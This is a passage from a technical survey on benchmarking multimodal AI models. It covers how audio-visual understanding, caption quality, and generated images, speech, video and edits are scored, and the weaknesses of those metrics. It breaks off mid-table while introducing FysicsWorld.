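The strongest objection to relying on joint questions alone is that a wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause. Gong and colleagues had experts examine 104 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes on AV-Odyssey. The model had misheard or misidentified the sound in 63% of them, and had reasoned badly from correctly perceived evidence in only 13%. A low score on the benchmark therefore mostly reflects poor hearing, which a pure listening test would measure more directly.

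### What multiple choice buys and what it gives up

All five suites use multiple choice. Gong and colleagues chose it because scoring needs neither human graders nor a judge model. Anyone who repeats the test will score the same answers the same way, at almost no cost. The score expected from random guessing is also known, and the NJU-LINK Team keeps this baseline valid by instructing models to pick the most likely option even if they can't see the video properly.

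AnyGPT scored 18.0% on OmniBench, which is below chance, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Li and colleagues found that some open models had trouble following instructions when given an image and a sound together. A multiple-choice score therefore depends on following the answer format as well as on understanding.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real situations often call for explanations and open answers, which WorldSense's multiple-choice format can't assess. The options also give hints and let a model recognise an answer it could not have produced.

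The NJU-LINK Team removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions to test whether the format overstates ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 41.5% to 27.1%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 29.3% to 17.3%, but guessing alone could explain these drops. Corrected for blind guessing, the models' multiple-choice scores correspond to 22% and 6%, which are lower than their scores without options. One possible reason is that the open version uses questions that make sense without options, which may be easier. Another is that well-made wrong options draw models away from answers they would otherwise have given.

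Zhang and colleagues leave the options out of 1,412 of OmniEval's questions. This removes the hints and the lucky guesses but makes scoring harder.

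## The case for testing models by the descriptions they write

Even without answer options, a question points a model to one part of a clip. In a caption task, the model receives only the clip and a request to describe it, so it has to decide what to report and can report things that never happened. *OmniCapBench* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, calls captioning video with sound "an ideal diagnostic task".

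A model can answer questions about a video's sound well and still leave sounds out when it describes the video. *UGC-VideoCaptioner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills on UGC-VideoCap, a suite of 1,000 TikTok videos. On questions about the source of a voice, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 93.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.5. When the models described the videos, a judge model scored Qwen's accounts of the sound at 48.2 and Gemini's at 70.8.

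The larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gets fewer than 2% of words wrong when it transcribes easy recordings. Yet in *AVoCaDO*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave it only 7.1 out of 100 for the dialogue in its captions. They then trained the same model to write captions, and its dialogue score rose to 76.9. The model could presumably already recognize much of the speech before this training. A caption score therefore depends on what a model tends to report as well as on what it perceives, and training can change what it reports.

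### Why word overlap fails on long captions

Researchers used to score captions by the words they shared with human-written ones. CIDEr, a popular measure of this kind from 2015, breaks each caption into sequences of one to four words and gives rare sequences more weight, so that a match on "red block" counts for more than a match on "on the". For sequences of $n$ words, the score of a caption $c$ against a set $R$ of human captions is

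$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \cos\big(g_n(c),\, g_n(r)\big),$$

where $g_n$ lists the weights of the sequences in a caption. The final score averages the four sequence lengths and runs from 0 to 10. *ExCap3D* (2025), which used CIDEr to score descriptions of objects in 3D scenes, notes that earlier work found a high correlation with human judgement.

Scoring by word overlap works best on one-sentence captions, because there are few ways to write "a child looks up". *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) points out that CIDEr and similar metrics were meant for short outputs with few correct answers. Captions of video with sound have since become much longer. Yan and colleagues count an average of 16 tokens per caption in VALOR-1M, an older dataset. The human captions used as references in *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) average 615 words.

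*X-Fusion* (2025) compared a model's long captions with short human captions of the same pictures and got a CIDEr score of 0.00001. Longer references don't solve the problem, because a correct caption can still share fewer phrases with them than a false one does, as with the kitchen clip. On detailed image captions, *GroundCap* (2025) found correlations weaker than 0.2 between human ratings and three other overlap measures. It left out CIDEr, which needs several references or a large body of text.

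### Counting facts

The simplest replacement is to have a judge model rate the whole caption. On UGC-VideoCap, GPT-4o rates the caption's audio content, visual content and detail from 1 to 5. The rating covers everything in the caption but doesn't show which facts were wrong, and it depends heavily on the judge. In *OmniCapBench*, three judge models rated the same captions this way, and the scores were 71.2, 83.1 and 93.9.

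Tang and colleagues split the reference into single facts instead. Annotators described 483 videos of 30 to 60 seconds, GPT-4o divided each description into facts, and people corrected the lists. GPT-3.5 then compares a model's caption with the list. It counts the facts that the caption leaves out ($M$), the facts that it gets wrong ($W$) and the claims that are not on the list at all ($X$). For a list of $N$ facts,

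$$\text{missing rate} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{invention rate} = \frac{W+X}{N},$$

and the total error is the sum of the two. (The paper calls invented content "hallucination", as most of the field does.) The invention rate is not the share of the caption that is false, because it divides by the number of facts in the reference, not by the number of claims in the caption. It can exceed 100%.

Suppose the reference for the kitchen clip lists ten facts: the child is on the floor, the room is a kitchen, the child picks up a block, the block is red, a dog barks, the dog stays off screen, the child looks up, the look follows the bark, the child drinks from a cup, and the drink comes last. Two models describe the clip:

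- Short caption: "A dog barks off screen, and then a child looks up."
- Long caption: "On a kitchen floor, a child in a yellow shirt picks up a red block. A brown dog runs in and barks. The child looks up, laughs, and then drinks milk from a blue cup while piano music plays."

The short caption contains four claims, all correct. The long one includes nine of the ten reference facts and adds seven claims that the reference doesn't support: the yellow shirt, the dog's colour, its entrance, the laugh, the milk, the blue cup and the music. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference facts that a caption includes, precision is the share of its claims that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

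| Measure | Short caption | Long caption | Better caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4/10 = 40% | 9/10 = 90% | Long |
| Precision | 4/4 = 100% | 9/16 = 56% | Short |
| F1 | 57% | 69% | Long |
| Total error (lower is better) | 60% + 0% = 60% | 0% + 70% = 70% | Short |

F1 and total error both take account of omissions and inventions, and they still pick different winners.

Real models show the same trade-off. In Tang and colleagues' results, VideoLLaMA 2 wrote short captions and had the lowest invention rate, 8.9%, but it missed 56.8% of the facts. Their own model, video-SALMONN 2, had the lowest total error, at 22.9%, against 38.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, they had trained it on pairs of captions ranked by the same error rates, so it was optimised for this measure. The benchmark is also a weak test of hearing, since only about six of the 34 facts per video concern sound. GPT-4o,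 given only the frames, missed fewer facts than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also had the sound.

Human judges compared 180 pairs of captions from four models, and the resulting Elo ratings ranked the models in the same order as total error. This is encouraging, but four models is a very small sample. The error rates also depend on which model is the judge. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes misjudged captions, so they repeated the test with GPT-4.1. In that test, video-SALMONN 2 had a total error of 38.8%, compared with 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

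### Lists instead of prose

*OmniCapBench* makes the facts easier to match by having the model write lists. For each of 786 videos, the model must list the people, objects and scenes, the sounds with their start and end times, and the camera shots. It must also link each sound to the shots it accompanies. A program rejects impossible times and broken links and matches most of the remaining entries to the reference. A judge model helps match the rest, then compares only the matched descriptions. With the same three judges as before, the scores were 56.8, 58.2 and 57.6. This stability makes the scores easier to compare, but doesn't show that they are correct.

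The lists also show where a model fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.2 on dialogue but 41.5 on other sounds, and 51.5 on attaching sounds to the right shots. MiniCPM-o-2.6 had the highest precision on scenes, 76.3, but its recall (coverage) was only 20.4. Even that precision is overstated, because the judge is given only entries that match something in the reference, so under the benchmark's scoring policy a wholly invented event doesn't lower the main precision scores.

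To compare this method with human judgement, the team chose 200-video sets on which older text-based scores rated a stronger and a weaker model about equal. Human auditors favoured the stronger models by 74.2% to 25.8%. The split under the new method was 70.6 to 29.4, according to an account in the Chinese press, 科技行者's *给AI视频字幕打分这件事，比你想象的难多了* (2026). The new method therefore agrees with people better than the older scores do on these videos. But the team selected videos on which the older scores failed, so the result doesn't show how often those scores fail in general.

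The team left specialised captioning models such as AVoCaDO out of the main comparison because those models could not follow the format. The format also tells a model exactly what to list, so it loses some of the advantage of free description, where the model has to decide what to report.

### Answering questions from the caption alone

Another approach reuses existing question sets. The model under test describes a video in a caption, and a second model answers the questions from that caption alone. If the caption omits a fact needed to answer a question, the second model should get that question wrong.

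This method can detect whether a caption gives sights and sounds in the right order. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe Daily-Omni's videos both with separate captions for picture and sound, joined end to end, and with a single caption covering both. The single caption raised accuracy by 15.8 points on average, and by 27.8 points on questions about which events happen at the same time. Separate captions of the kitchen clip would mention the bark and the look, but not which came first.

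The scores depend greatly on whether the model answering from the captions may guess. *Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to answer Daily-Omni's questions from captions. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, told it not to answer when the caption lacked the information, and marked unanswered questions wrong.

| Model that wrote the captions | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Chen and colleagues |
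|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 60.2 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 59.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.9 | 13.4 |

The order is the same, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B loses almost three quarters of its score. Since the looser version also rewards lucky guesses, the stricter one is a better measure of what the captions contain. Neither version penalises an invented detail unless a question covers it, so the piano music in the long kitchen caption would usually not lower the score.

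Models that write better captions also don't always answer questions better. Video-SALMONN 2 had a total captioning error of 22.9%, down from 50.7% for the model it started from, but its accuracy on MLVU, a set of questions about long videos, was slightly lower, at 68.0% compared with 69.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that captioning and answering questions may draw on different abilities.

### Filling in the blanks

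Ma and colleagues introduced Omni-Cloze, which turns the reference into a fill-in-the-blanks test. A passage about the kitchen clip might include "the child picks up a ___ block", with the options red, blue, green, yellow and "not given". A language model fills in the blank using only the caption under test. Given the short caption, it chooses "not given", which counts as an omission. If a caption describes a blue block, the model wrongly chooses "blue", which counts as an invention.

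The benchmark has 2,320 clips, averaging 34 seconds, with 30 blanks each. About a third of the blanks concern sound, and another 14% need both sound and picture. The language model fills all 30 in one call, whereas VDC, an earlier benchmark for silent video, needs 38 calls for 19 questions. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, is the share of correct answers among the blanks for which the caption supplied an answer.

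| Model | Correct | Not given | Wrong | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 56.4 | 33.2 | 10.4 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 51.1 | 5.2 | 89 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 39.5 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.6 | 80.9 | 2.5 | 87 |

The models differ far more in how much they report than in how often they are right. Omni-Captioner has the highest coverage but the lowest precision. Ma and colleagues also built this model, and the same automated pipeline produced its training captions and the descriptions behind the test passages, so the model may have learned to mention the kinds of detail the test checks for.

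Across seven models, Omni-Cloze scores correlated at 0.91 with Elo ratings from human comparisons of 500 caption pairs. The correlation was 0.86 for VDC's score and 0.83 for Tang and colleagues' measure, but these differences mean little with only seven models. The annotators also judged how detailed the captions were, so the result supports Omni-Cloze more as a measure of coverage than of accuracy.

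Newer models report more detail. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) used Omni-Cloze to test Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's captions led to 59.5% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. When it received the sound without the picture, the share of correct answers rose to 64.1%. Seeing the video apparently led the model to leave out some of what it could hear, and a direct question about the sound could easily fail to reveal this.

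### Long captions and incomplete references

One objection to caption tests is that they reward length, and tests that score only coverage do. Ma and colleagues found that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions grew longer, both the share of details they captured and the share they got wrong increased. For image captions, *CapArena* (2025) tested a rule that always prefers the longer caption. The rule agreed fairly well with people on individual pairs but ranked the models less well.

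The advantage of length seems to level off, though. *CaptionQA* (2025) had models answer questions from image captions. Lengthening the captions from 21 to 317 words raised scores by 33.8%, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35%. Reporting precision alongside coverage removes most of the remaining advantage, because a padded caption then also has to be accurate to score well.

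Incomplete references are harder to deal with. Suppose the child in the kitchen does wear a yellow shirt and drink from a blue cup, but the annotator didn't write this down. If those two details no longer count as inventions, the long caption's total error falls from 70% to 50%, and it beats the short one. Tang and colleagues' measure counts such true additions as errors. Omni-Cloze ignores anything outside its blanks, so it doesn't penalize true additions, but it also misses inventions such as the piano music. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

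Telling the two apart requires going back to the video. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* proposes evaluating captions by having people correct them, which is related to an older measure that counts the edits a person makes to reach an acceptable text. Human correction costs more than automatic scoring, and people also disagree about long captions. In *VELA* (2025), six people rated how well long captions described images. The rank correlation between their ratings and the dataset's own human ratings was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even a good automatic score may not closely match one set of human ratings.

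## The case for scoring the images, speech and video that models produce

Understanding tests can't score a model such as Gemini Omni Flash, because its only output is video with sound. They also show little about what other unified models can make. A model could describe the kitchen clip without error but put the dog in the frame when asked to generate a similar one. Many benchmark designers therefore score the images, speech and video that models produce.

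Generated images, speech and video are hard to score because a generation prompt has no single right answer. *VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a real recording is a poor reference for a video generated from text, and instead checks whether the text, picture and sound agree with one another. Most generation benchmarks similarly break an output into properties and score each one separately.

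### Images: objects and knowledge

The easiest prompts to score are for things that a program can find in a picture. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 such prompts, generated from templates using 80 types of everyday object, 11 colours and numbers from two to four.

| Task | Prompts | Example of the format |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a dog |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a dog and a cup |
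| Counting | 80 | a photo of three cups |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a red cup |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog to the left of a cup |
| Two objects, two colours | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a brown dog |

For the last example, an object detector (a model that finds and outlines things in pictures) looks for a cup and a dog. The program crops the image to each object, replaces the background with grey, and passes the result to CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures. CLIP picks the best-fitting phrase from a list covering all 11 colours. The image passes only if the cup is classed as red and the dog as brown, so a picture with the colours swapped fails. For position, the program compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. The overall score is the average of the six tasks' pass rates, so each task counts equally.

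The test from Ghosh and colleagues shows exactly why an image failed, which an embedding score can't do. But it checks only what the prompt mentions. If the prompt asks for a dog and a cup, an image with both passes even if it is ugly or has a second dog. The detector also makes mistakes, especially with clip art and overlapping objects of the same type.

In 2023, the best model on GenEval, IF-XL, got 61% of images right, and no model got more than 15% right on position. By March 2026, *RAISE* (2026) had reported an overall score of 94%, with 100% on prompts with two objects and 98% on colour. Its method refines an image repeatedly and uses vision tools to check each attempt against the prompt, so part of the score comes from checking and retrying rather than from the image generator alone. GenEval is now too easy to separate the best systems, and since its scoring matches human annotators'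 judgements only 83% of the time, small differences between top scores mean little.

GenEval's prompts also name everything that the picture has to show. *WISE*, which Niu and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a model can work out what to draw. Its 1,000 prompts draw on cultural knowledge, on reasoning about time and space, and on natural science. One asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, so the model has to draw a violin although the prompt never mentions one. GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 on consistency with the intended meaning ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$), and the benchmark combines the ratings:

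$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

Most of the score depends on getting the content right, but a beautiful, realistic photograph of a piano would still score 0.3 out of 1, because it would get zero for consistency and full marks for the rest. A low score may mean that the model hasn't learned that Einstein played the violin, or that it has learned this but fails to use it when generating the image. Asking the same model in text which instrument Einstein played would help to distinguish the two causes.

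### Speech: words, voice and naturalness

Testers measure how intelligible generated speech is by transcribing it and computing the word error rate. In *JoVA*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) used the speech recogniser Whisper to do this for videos with sound. On their own suite, JoVABench-Gen, the rate was 15% for LTX-2, 19% for their model JoVA and 108% for JavisDiT. JavisDiT's high rate is unsurprising because its developers had filtered most videos of people talking out of its training data (*JavisDiT*, 2025).

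A model can read a text clearly in the wrong voice and still have a word error rate of zero. When a model has to imitate a particular speaker, testers therefore also measure speaker similarity. They usually use an encoder trained to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person. A high cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated speech and the reference recording suggests that the voices match. This measure doesn't depend on the words, so a model that replayed the reference recording would get a perfect score, which is why testers need to measure word error rate as well.

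In longer videos, each speaker's voice also has to stay the same. *MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) supplies 65 voice recordings for models to imitate and scores how well the output matches them. It separately scores whether each speaker's voice remains stable from one shot to the next. A model could score well on stability even if the voice never resembled the recording.

How natural speech sounds is a matter of opinion, so researchers have traditionally asked listeners to rate it from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score. Hua and colleagues use NISQA, a model that predicts this score from the sound alone. Veo 3 had the highest predicted score of the nine systems on the speech in their suite, at only 3.1.

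When the speaker is visible, the lips have to match the speech as well. The mouth fills only about 2.3% of the frame, so a model can render it poorly and still make a good-looking video. Huang and colleagues showed this by training versions of JoVA with and without extra weight on the mouth area.

| Measure | No extra weight | Chosen weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lip match (higher is better) | 1.39 | 6.70 |
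| Word error rate (lower is better) | 17% | 19% |
| Sound production quality | 6.44 | 6.49 |
| Visual aesthetics | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Someone who looked only at the last three rows would have seen almost no difference between the two versions, which is good evidence for scoring each property separately.

### Five scores for video with sound

Benchmarks of video with sound usually cover five properties. For each property, the last column of the table gives a fault in a generated kitchen clip that the measure should catch.

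| Property | Common measure | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | Distance from real videos, or a predicted rating | The child's hand melts into the block |
| Sound quality | Distance from real recordings, or a predicted rating | The bark crackles |
| Match to the prompt | Similarity of text to video, and of text to sound | A cat meows instead |
| Match between sound and picture | Similarity of frames to sound | Heavy traffic drowns out the kitchen |
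| Timing | Estimated offset | The child looks up a second before the bark |

**Picture quality.** The Fréchet video distance compares a whole collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. An encoder turns each video into a list of numbers, and the tester computes the mean $\mu$ of each collection and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *JavisDiT++*, give the distance as

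$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Lower scores are better. The measure scores collections of videos, so it can't identify individual bad clips. It also doesn't take the prompts into account, so a model could score well with realistic videos that don't match them.

The Fréchet audio distance applies the same formula to sound, but other measures of sound can contradict it. *MOVA* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026) compared three models that generate sound from text. TangoFLUX had the worst Fréchet distance, 80.5 compared with about 72 for the other two, but it had the best results on the three remaining measures, including how well the sound matched the text.

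AudioBox predicts human ratings of a recording's enjoyment, usefulness, production quality and production complexity. Hua and colleagues add the first three scores, subtract complexity, and divide by four, citing earlier work suggesting that people prefer less complex recordings. However, subtracting complexity may penalise a soundtrack with a bark, footsteps and a boiling kettle even when the prompt included all three.

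**Match to the prompt, and between sound and picture.** These scores compare embeddings. ImageBind, an encoder for text, images and sound, puts all three in the same space, so a tester can compare any two of them. The audio-visual harmony score, or AVHScore, takes the cosine between the embedding $f(v_i)$ of each frame and the embedding $g(a)$ of the whole soundtrack, and averages it over all $N$ frames:

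$$\text{AVHScore} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(v_i), g(a)\big)$$

Averaging the similarity between sound and video over all frames can hide a short mismatch. *JavisDiT* therefore introduced JavisScore, which splits the video into overlapping two-second windows, averages only the 40% of frames in each window that match the sound least, and then averages the results over all windows. If six of a window's ten frames have a similarity of 0.30 and four have 0.05, the plain average is 0.20, but JavisScore gives the window 0.05 because it counts only the four worst frames.

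Both scores favour sounds whose source is in view, so a kitchen video may score lower for correctly keeping the dog off screen. *JavisDiT* reports lower JavisScores for off-screen sounds and treats this as a weakness of the models, but the way the score is calculated could explain at least part of the difference.

**Timing.** Embedding scores may miss a dog's bark that comes a second early or late, because the shift barely changes what the picture and the sound contain. SynchFormer, a model trained to detect misaligned sound, places each video on a 21-step scale from −10 (far off in one direction) to 10 (far off in the other). The DeSync score is the absolute value of this offset, so lower is better.

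*JavisDiT* also tested how well such measures detect mismatches between sound and video. Of the 3,000 test videos, about 1,000 had matching sound. Most of the other 2,000 or so had a mismatch, such as a shifted soundtrack, a missing sound or a new soundtrack that a model had generated from the caption. A good measure should give the matching version in each pair the higher score, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. JavisScore did so 75% of the time, compared with 53% for AV-Align, an older measure that checks for movement when a sound starts.

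SynchFormer was correct only 40% of the time, or 78% if ties count as correct. Its scale apparently has steps so coarse that the two versions often got the same value. Measures with such error rates can still be useful for comparing models over thousands of videos, but they are unreliable for judging a single video.

### How four suites use these scores

#### JavisBench

JavisBench has 10,140 prompts, all based on real videos. Most of the videos are YouTube clips from the second half of 2024, which models are less likely to have seen in training. One model described the picture and another the sound. The second model wasn't given the first description, because including it had led the model to describe sounds that weren't in the video. A third model merged the two descriptions into a prompt and checked for contradictions. A sound described in error does less harm here than in a question-answering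 benchmark, because it only adds something for the generated video to include.

Models have to produce four seconds of low-resolution video for each prompt, and about three quarters of the prompts involve several sound events. The table gives some of the results Liu and colleagues reported in February 2026. FoleyCrafter adds sound to a silent video made by another model, so it has no picture score of its own.

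| Model | Picture distance (lower is better) | Sound distance (lower is better) | AVHScore | JavisScore | DeSync (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavisDiT++ | 141.5 | 5.5 | 0.184 | 0.159 | 0.83 |
| JavisDiT | 204.1 | 7.2 | 0.179 | 0.154 | 1.04 |
| UniVerse-1 | 194.2 | 8.7 | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.93 |
| FoleyCrafter | – | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.151 | 0.95 |

The paper lists JavisScore and DeSync together as measures of synchrony, but UniVerse-1 scores half as high as JavisDiT on JavisScore and better than it on DeSync. This makes sense if JavisScore mainly reflects whether sounds come from the right things and DeSync reflects whether they come at the right time.

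JavisDiT++ leads on most measures, with two caveats. Liu and colleagues trained it on pairs of videos that they had ranked with ImageBind and SynchFormer, two models that also produce several of the benchmark's scores. The researchers also tested the commercial model Veo 3 on only 100 prompts and left it out of the full comparison, so these are only the best scores among open models.

#### VABench

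VABench covers 15 dimensions with 778 text prompts, 521 images to turn into video with sound, and 116 prompts for stereo sound. For each of the text prompts and images, language models wrote three to seven questions about the sound and three to seven about the picture, and people checked them. A judge model then decides how many of these details are correct in the video. For the kitchen prompt, one question might be whether the dog stays out of sight, a condition that embeddings handle badly.

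| Measure, from text prompts | Veo 3 Fast | Sora 2 | Wan 2.5 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality and naturalness | 3.07 | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| Sound aesthetics | 3.54 | 2.87 | 3.06 |
| Match between sound and picture | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.210 |
| Lip match | 3.29 | 2.66 | 3.67 |
| Timing offset (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Visual realism, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.81 | 4.67 |
| Sound details correct | 80.0% | 80.8% | 79.9% |
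| Picture details correct | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.3% |

These were leading models in late 2025, and each does best on at least one measure. Wan 2.5 has the best scores for timing and lip sync but the lowest for how well the sound matches the picture. Any overall ranking would depend on how much weight each measure gets.

The choice of measure also affects which system looks better. Kling 2.5 Turbo makes silent video, but with sound added by a separate model, MMAudio, it scored 0.293 for the match between sound and picture, well above Sora 2. However, it got only 73% of the sound details right, against Sora 2's 81%. The questions also separate systems better than the judge model's general ratings. All nine systems scored between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for overall alignment of sound and picture, while their scores on sound details ranged from 56% to 81%.

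The stereo test shows that a model can score well on a measure without doing what was asked. Hua and colleagues asked for different sounds on the left and right, and found that no model could reliably produce them. Wan 2.5 scored best on technical fidelity because its sound was almost mono, which made its two channels very consistent with each other.

#### AVBench

In *AVBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose judge models overlook small mismatches because they haven't been trained to notice them. Their suite has 470 prompts about people and scores outputs on ten dimensions. The normal set has one or two speakers in quiet surroundings, while the hard set has up to four speakers, with overlapping speech, noise and sudden changes of emotion.

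To train their own scorers, they took 30,000 real clips and introduced faults. They shifted the sound by as little as 0.2 seconds, changed its pitch or speed, and altered one to three words of the description. A scorer sees a clip and a question such as "Does the audio accurately match the video content?" and has to answer yes or no. The score is the probability of yes as a share of the two:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

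Two clips that both get a yes can therefore have different scores, such as 0.95 and 0.60. The scorers learned from real videos with artificial faults, so the main risk is that generated videos may have other kinds of faults. Yang and colleagues also propose using the scorers to train video models, which might improve the models but would make the benchmark less independent of them.

#### MSAVBench

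MSAVBench tests how well models generate short films, while the other three suites mostly test single short clips. Its 286 prompts describe films of two to 15 shots, with an average of 7.7, and specify camera angles, transitions and dialogue. The suite has 20 metrics on four levels.

| Level | Metrics | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 5 | Coherence of the story, lip match, whether the right person is speaking, timing, visual quality |
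| Across shots | 8 | Stability of layout, subject, background, style, lighting, colour, music and voices |
| Within a shot | 5 | Layout, camera instructions, sound quality, on-screen text, spoken words |
| Reference material | 2 | Likeness to a given picture and a given voice |

A program has to find the cuts in a video before it can compare shots, and one missed cut can distort several scores. So Wei and colleagues use a vision-language model to check the cuts and merge or split shots as needed. For subjective qualities such as story coherence, the judge model answers multiple-choice questions written for each prompt, which gives more stable results than asking it for a number.

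The overall score averages 11 dimensions, after merging overlapping metrics. It then applies a penalty based on the share of requested shots that the model produced. Without this penalty, a model could avoid most consistency problems by making one good shot and stopping.

Wei and colleagues tested 19 models. The closed models were well ahead of the open ones, but even they struggled with camera instructions and with matching sound to picture in detail. Making the video first and dubbing it afterwards did not work well enough for films of this kind.

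### An edit has to change one thing and keep the rest

A model can make the requested change but preserve nothing else, or leave everything as it was, as with the doorbell edit of the kitchen clip. Suppose the input is a photograph of the child and the instruction is "make the red block blue". One model returns the photograph unchanged, and another draws a different child in a different kitchen with a blue block. A simple average of the scores for the change, preservation and picture quality would give both models about two thirds of the marks.

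Benchmarks avoid this by combining the scores differently. GEdit-Bench, which the Chinese company StepFun released in 2025 with its model Step1X-Edit, has 606 instructions based on requests from real users. A judge model rates each edit from 0 to 10 on whether the change succeeded, on whether the rest survived, and on picture quality. The benchmark takes the lower of the first two ratings and then the geometric mean of that and quality:

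$$\text{overall} = \sqrt{\min(\text{change}, \text{preservation}) \times \text{quality}}$$

The untouched photograph gets 0 for change, 10 for preservation and 10 for quality. The benchmark uses the lower of the change and preservation scores, so the overall score is $\sqrt{0 \times 10} = 0$. If it averaged those two scores instead, the photograph would get $\sqrt{5 \times 10} \approx 7.1$ out of 10.

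ImgEdit (Ye et al., 2025) rates the same three criteria from 1 to 5 and averages them, but the ratings for quality and preservation can't exceed the rating for following the instruction. The untouched photograph therefore gets 1 on all three. A low preservation rating doesn't lower the other two, so the new picture of a different child still gets full marks for the change and for quality.

RISEBench (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 360 image-editing tasks that require reasoning about time, cause, space or logic. For example, a model might have to show how a scene will look some hours later when the prompt doesn't include what will have changed. A judge model rates the reasoning, how well the rest of the image is preserved, and how plausible the picture looks. An edit passes only if it gets full marks on every criterion that applies. The best model in the original paper passed fewer than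 30% of the tasks.

The next table applies the three rules to the same outputs, assuming that the judge gives the lowest mark for a complete failure and full marks for a complete success. The third output, a careful edit with small flaws, gets 8 out of 10 or 4 out of 5 on everything.

| Output | Plain average (0–10) | GEdit-Bench (0–10) | ImgEdit (1–5) | RISEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 6.7 | 0 | 1.0 | Fail |
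| Different child, blue block | 6.7 | 0 | 3.7 | Fail |
| Careful edit with small flaws | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | Fail |

All three benchmarks penalise a model that returns the image unchanged. They differ in how they score a model that redraws the whole picture, and ImgEdit scores it almost as high as one that makes a careful edit. RISEBench's all-or-nothing rule is the hardest to exploit, but it gives an edit with a small flaw the same score as a complete failure. Reasoning-based edits also test understanding, so they resemble the coupled tasks in mixed suites.

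### Editing video and sound together

Editing tests for video with sound are less developed. A typical instruction in JoVABench-Edit is to replace the beach behind a speaker with a kitchen and change what the speaker says. The lips must then change to match the new speech while the face and clothes stay the same, so the instruction determines what the model should preserve.

Huang and colleagues report seven automatic scores: two for lip match, and one each for consistency between frames, match to the text, visual quality and variety, aesthetics, and motion. None of them compares the edited video with the original. A model could replace the speaker with someone else without lowering its scores, as long as the new person's lips matched the speech.

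The score for consistency between frames is especially uninformative. It measures how similar each frame is to the next, so a video that never changes would score 1. All 11 systems scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

JoVA had the best lip match, at 5.88. Ditto, a video editor, scored almost the same, 5.85, when combined with the lip-matching tool Wav2Lip. That pipeline had an easier task, because it received the correct speech as a recording while JoVA had to generate it. Ditto with Wav2Lip matched the text slightly better than JoVA, at 0.23 against 0.21.

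Only human raters judged whether the edits preserved the rest of the video. Huang and colleagues had 21 participants rate 50 edits on how well they followed the instruction, which included leaving everything else unchanged. JoVA scored 3.85 out of 5 and Ditto with Wav2Lip scored 3.30, a much clearer difference than in the lip scores. Because the rating combines editing and preservation, it can't show whether JoVA was better at making the requested changes or at keeping everything else the same.

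For some edits, a program could easily test preservation by comparing the original and edited files. For example, replacing the bark in the kitchen clip with a doorbell should leave every frame unchanged, along with the sound before and after the bark. JoVA's joint editing is so far limited to scenes of people speaking, because matched pairs of original and edited videos are hard to obtain for other scenes.

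## The case for testing understanding and generation in one suite

Even a simple image edit takes some understanding, because a model asked to turn a red block blue first has to find the block. Some benchmark designers therefore conclude that one suite should test understanding and generation together. *MME-Unify* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that readers can't compare unified models' results fairly, because developers pick different benchmarks for each skill.

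Designers who want a single suite disagree about what belongs in it. Some want it to cover every kind of input and output that an any-to-any model might handle. Others want coupled tasks, in which one skill depends on the other. Coverage alone doesn't test whether the skills support each other, since a model could answer questions about a kitchen clip and also make a good kitchen video without either skill helping the other. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) distinguishes both approaches from a third, which checks whether a model's outputs in different modalities agree. Its own test is a multi-turn dialogue that mixes text and images.

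### Covering every input and output

*FysicsWorld* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assembles 3,268 samples in 16 tasks, with text, images, sound and video as both inputs and outputs, and tests more than 30 models. The table groups the tasks by what the model has to do.

| What the model has to do | Tasks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
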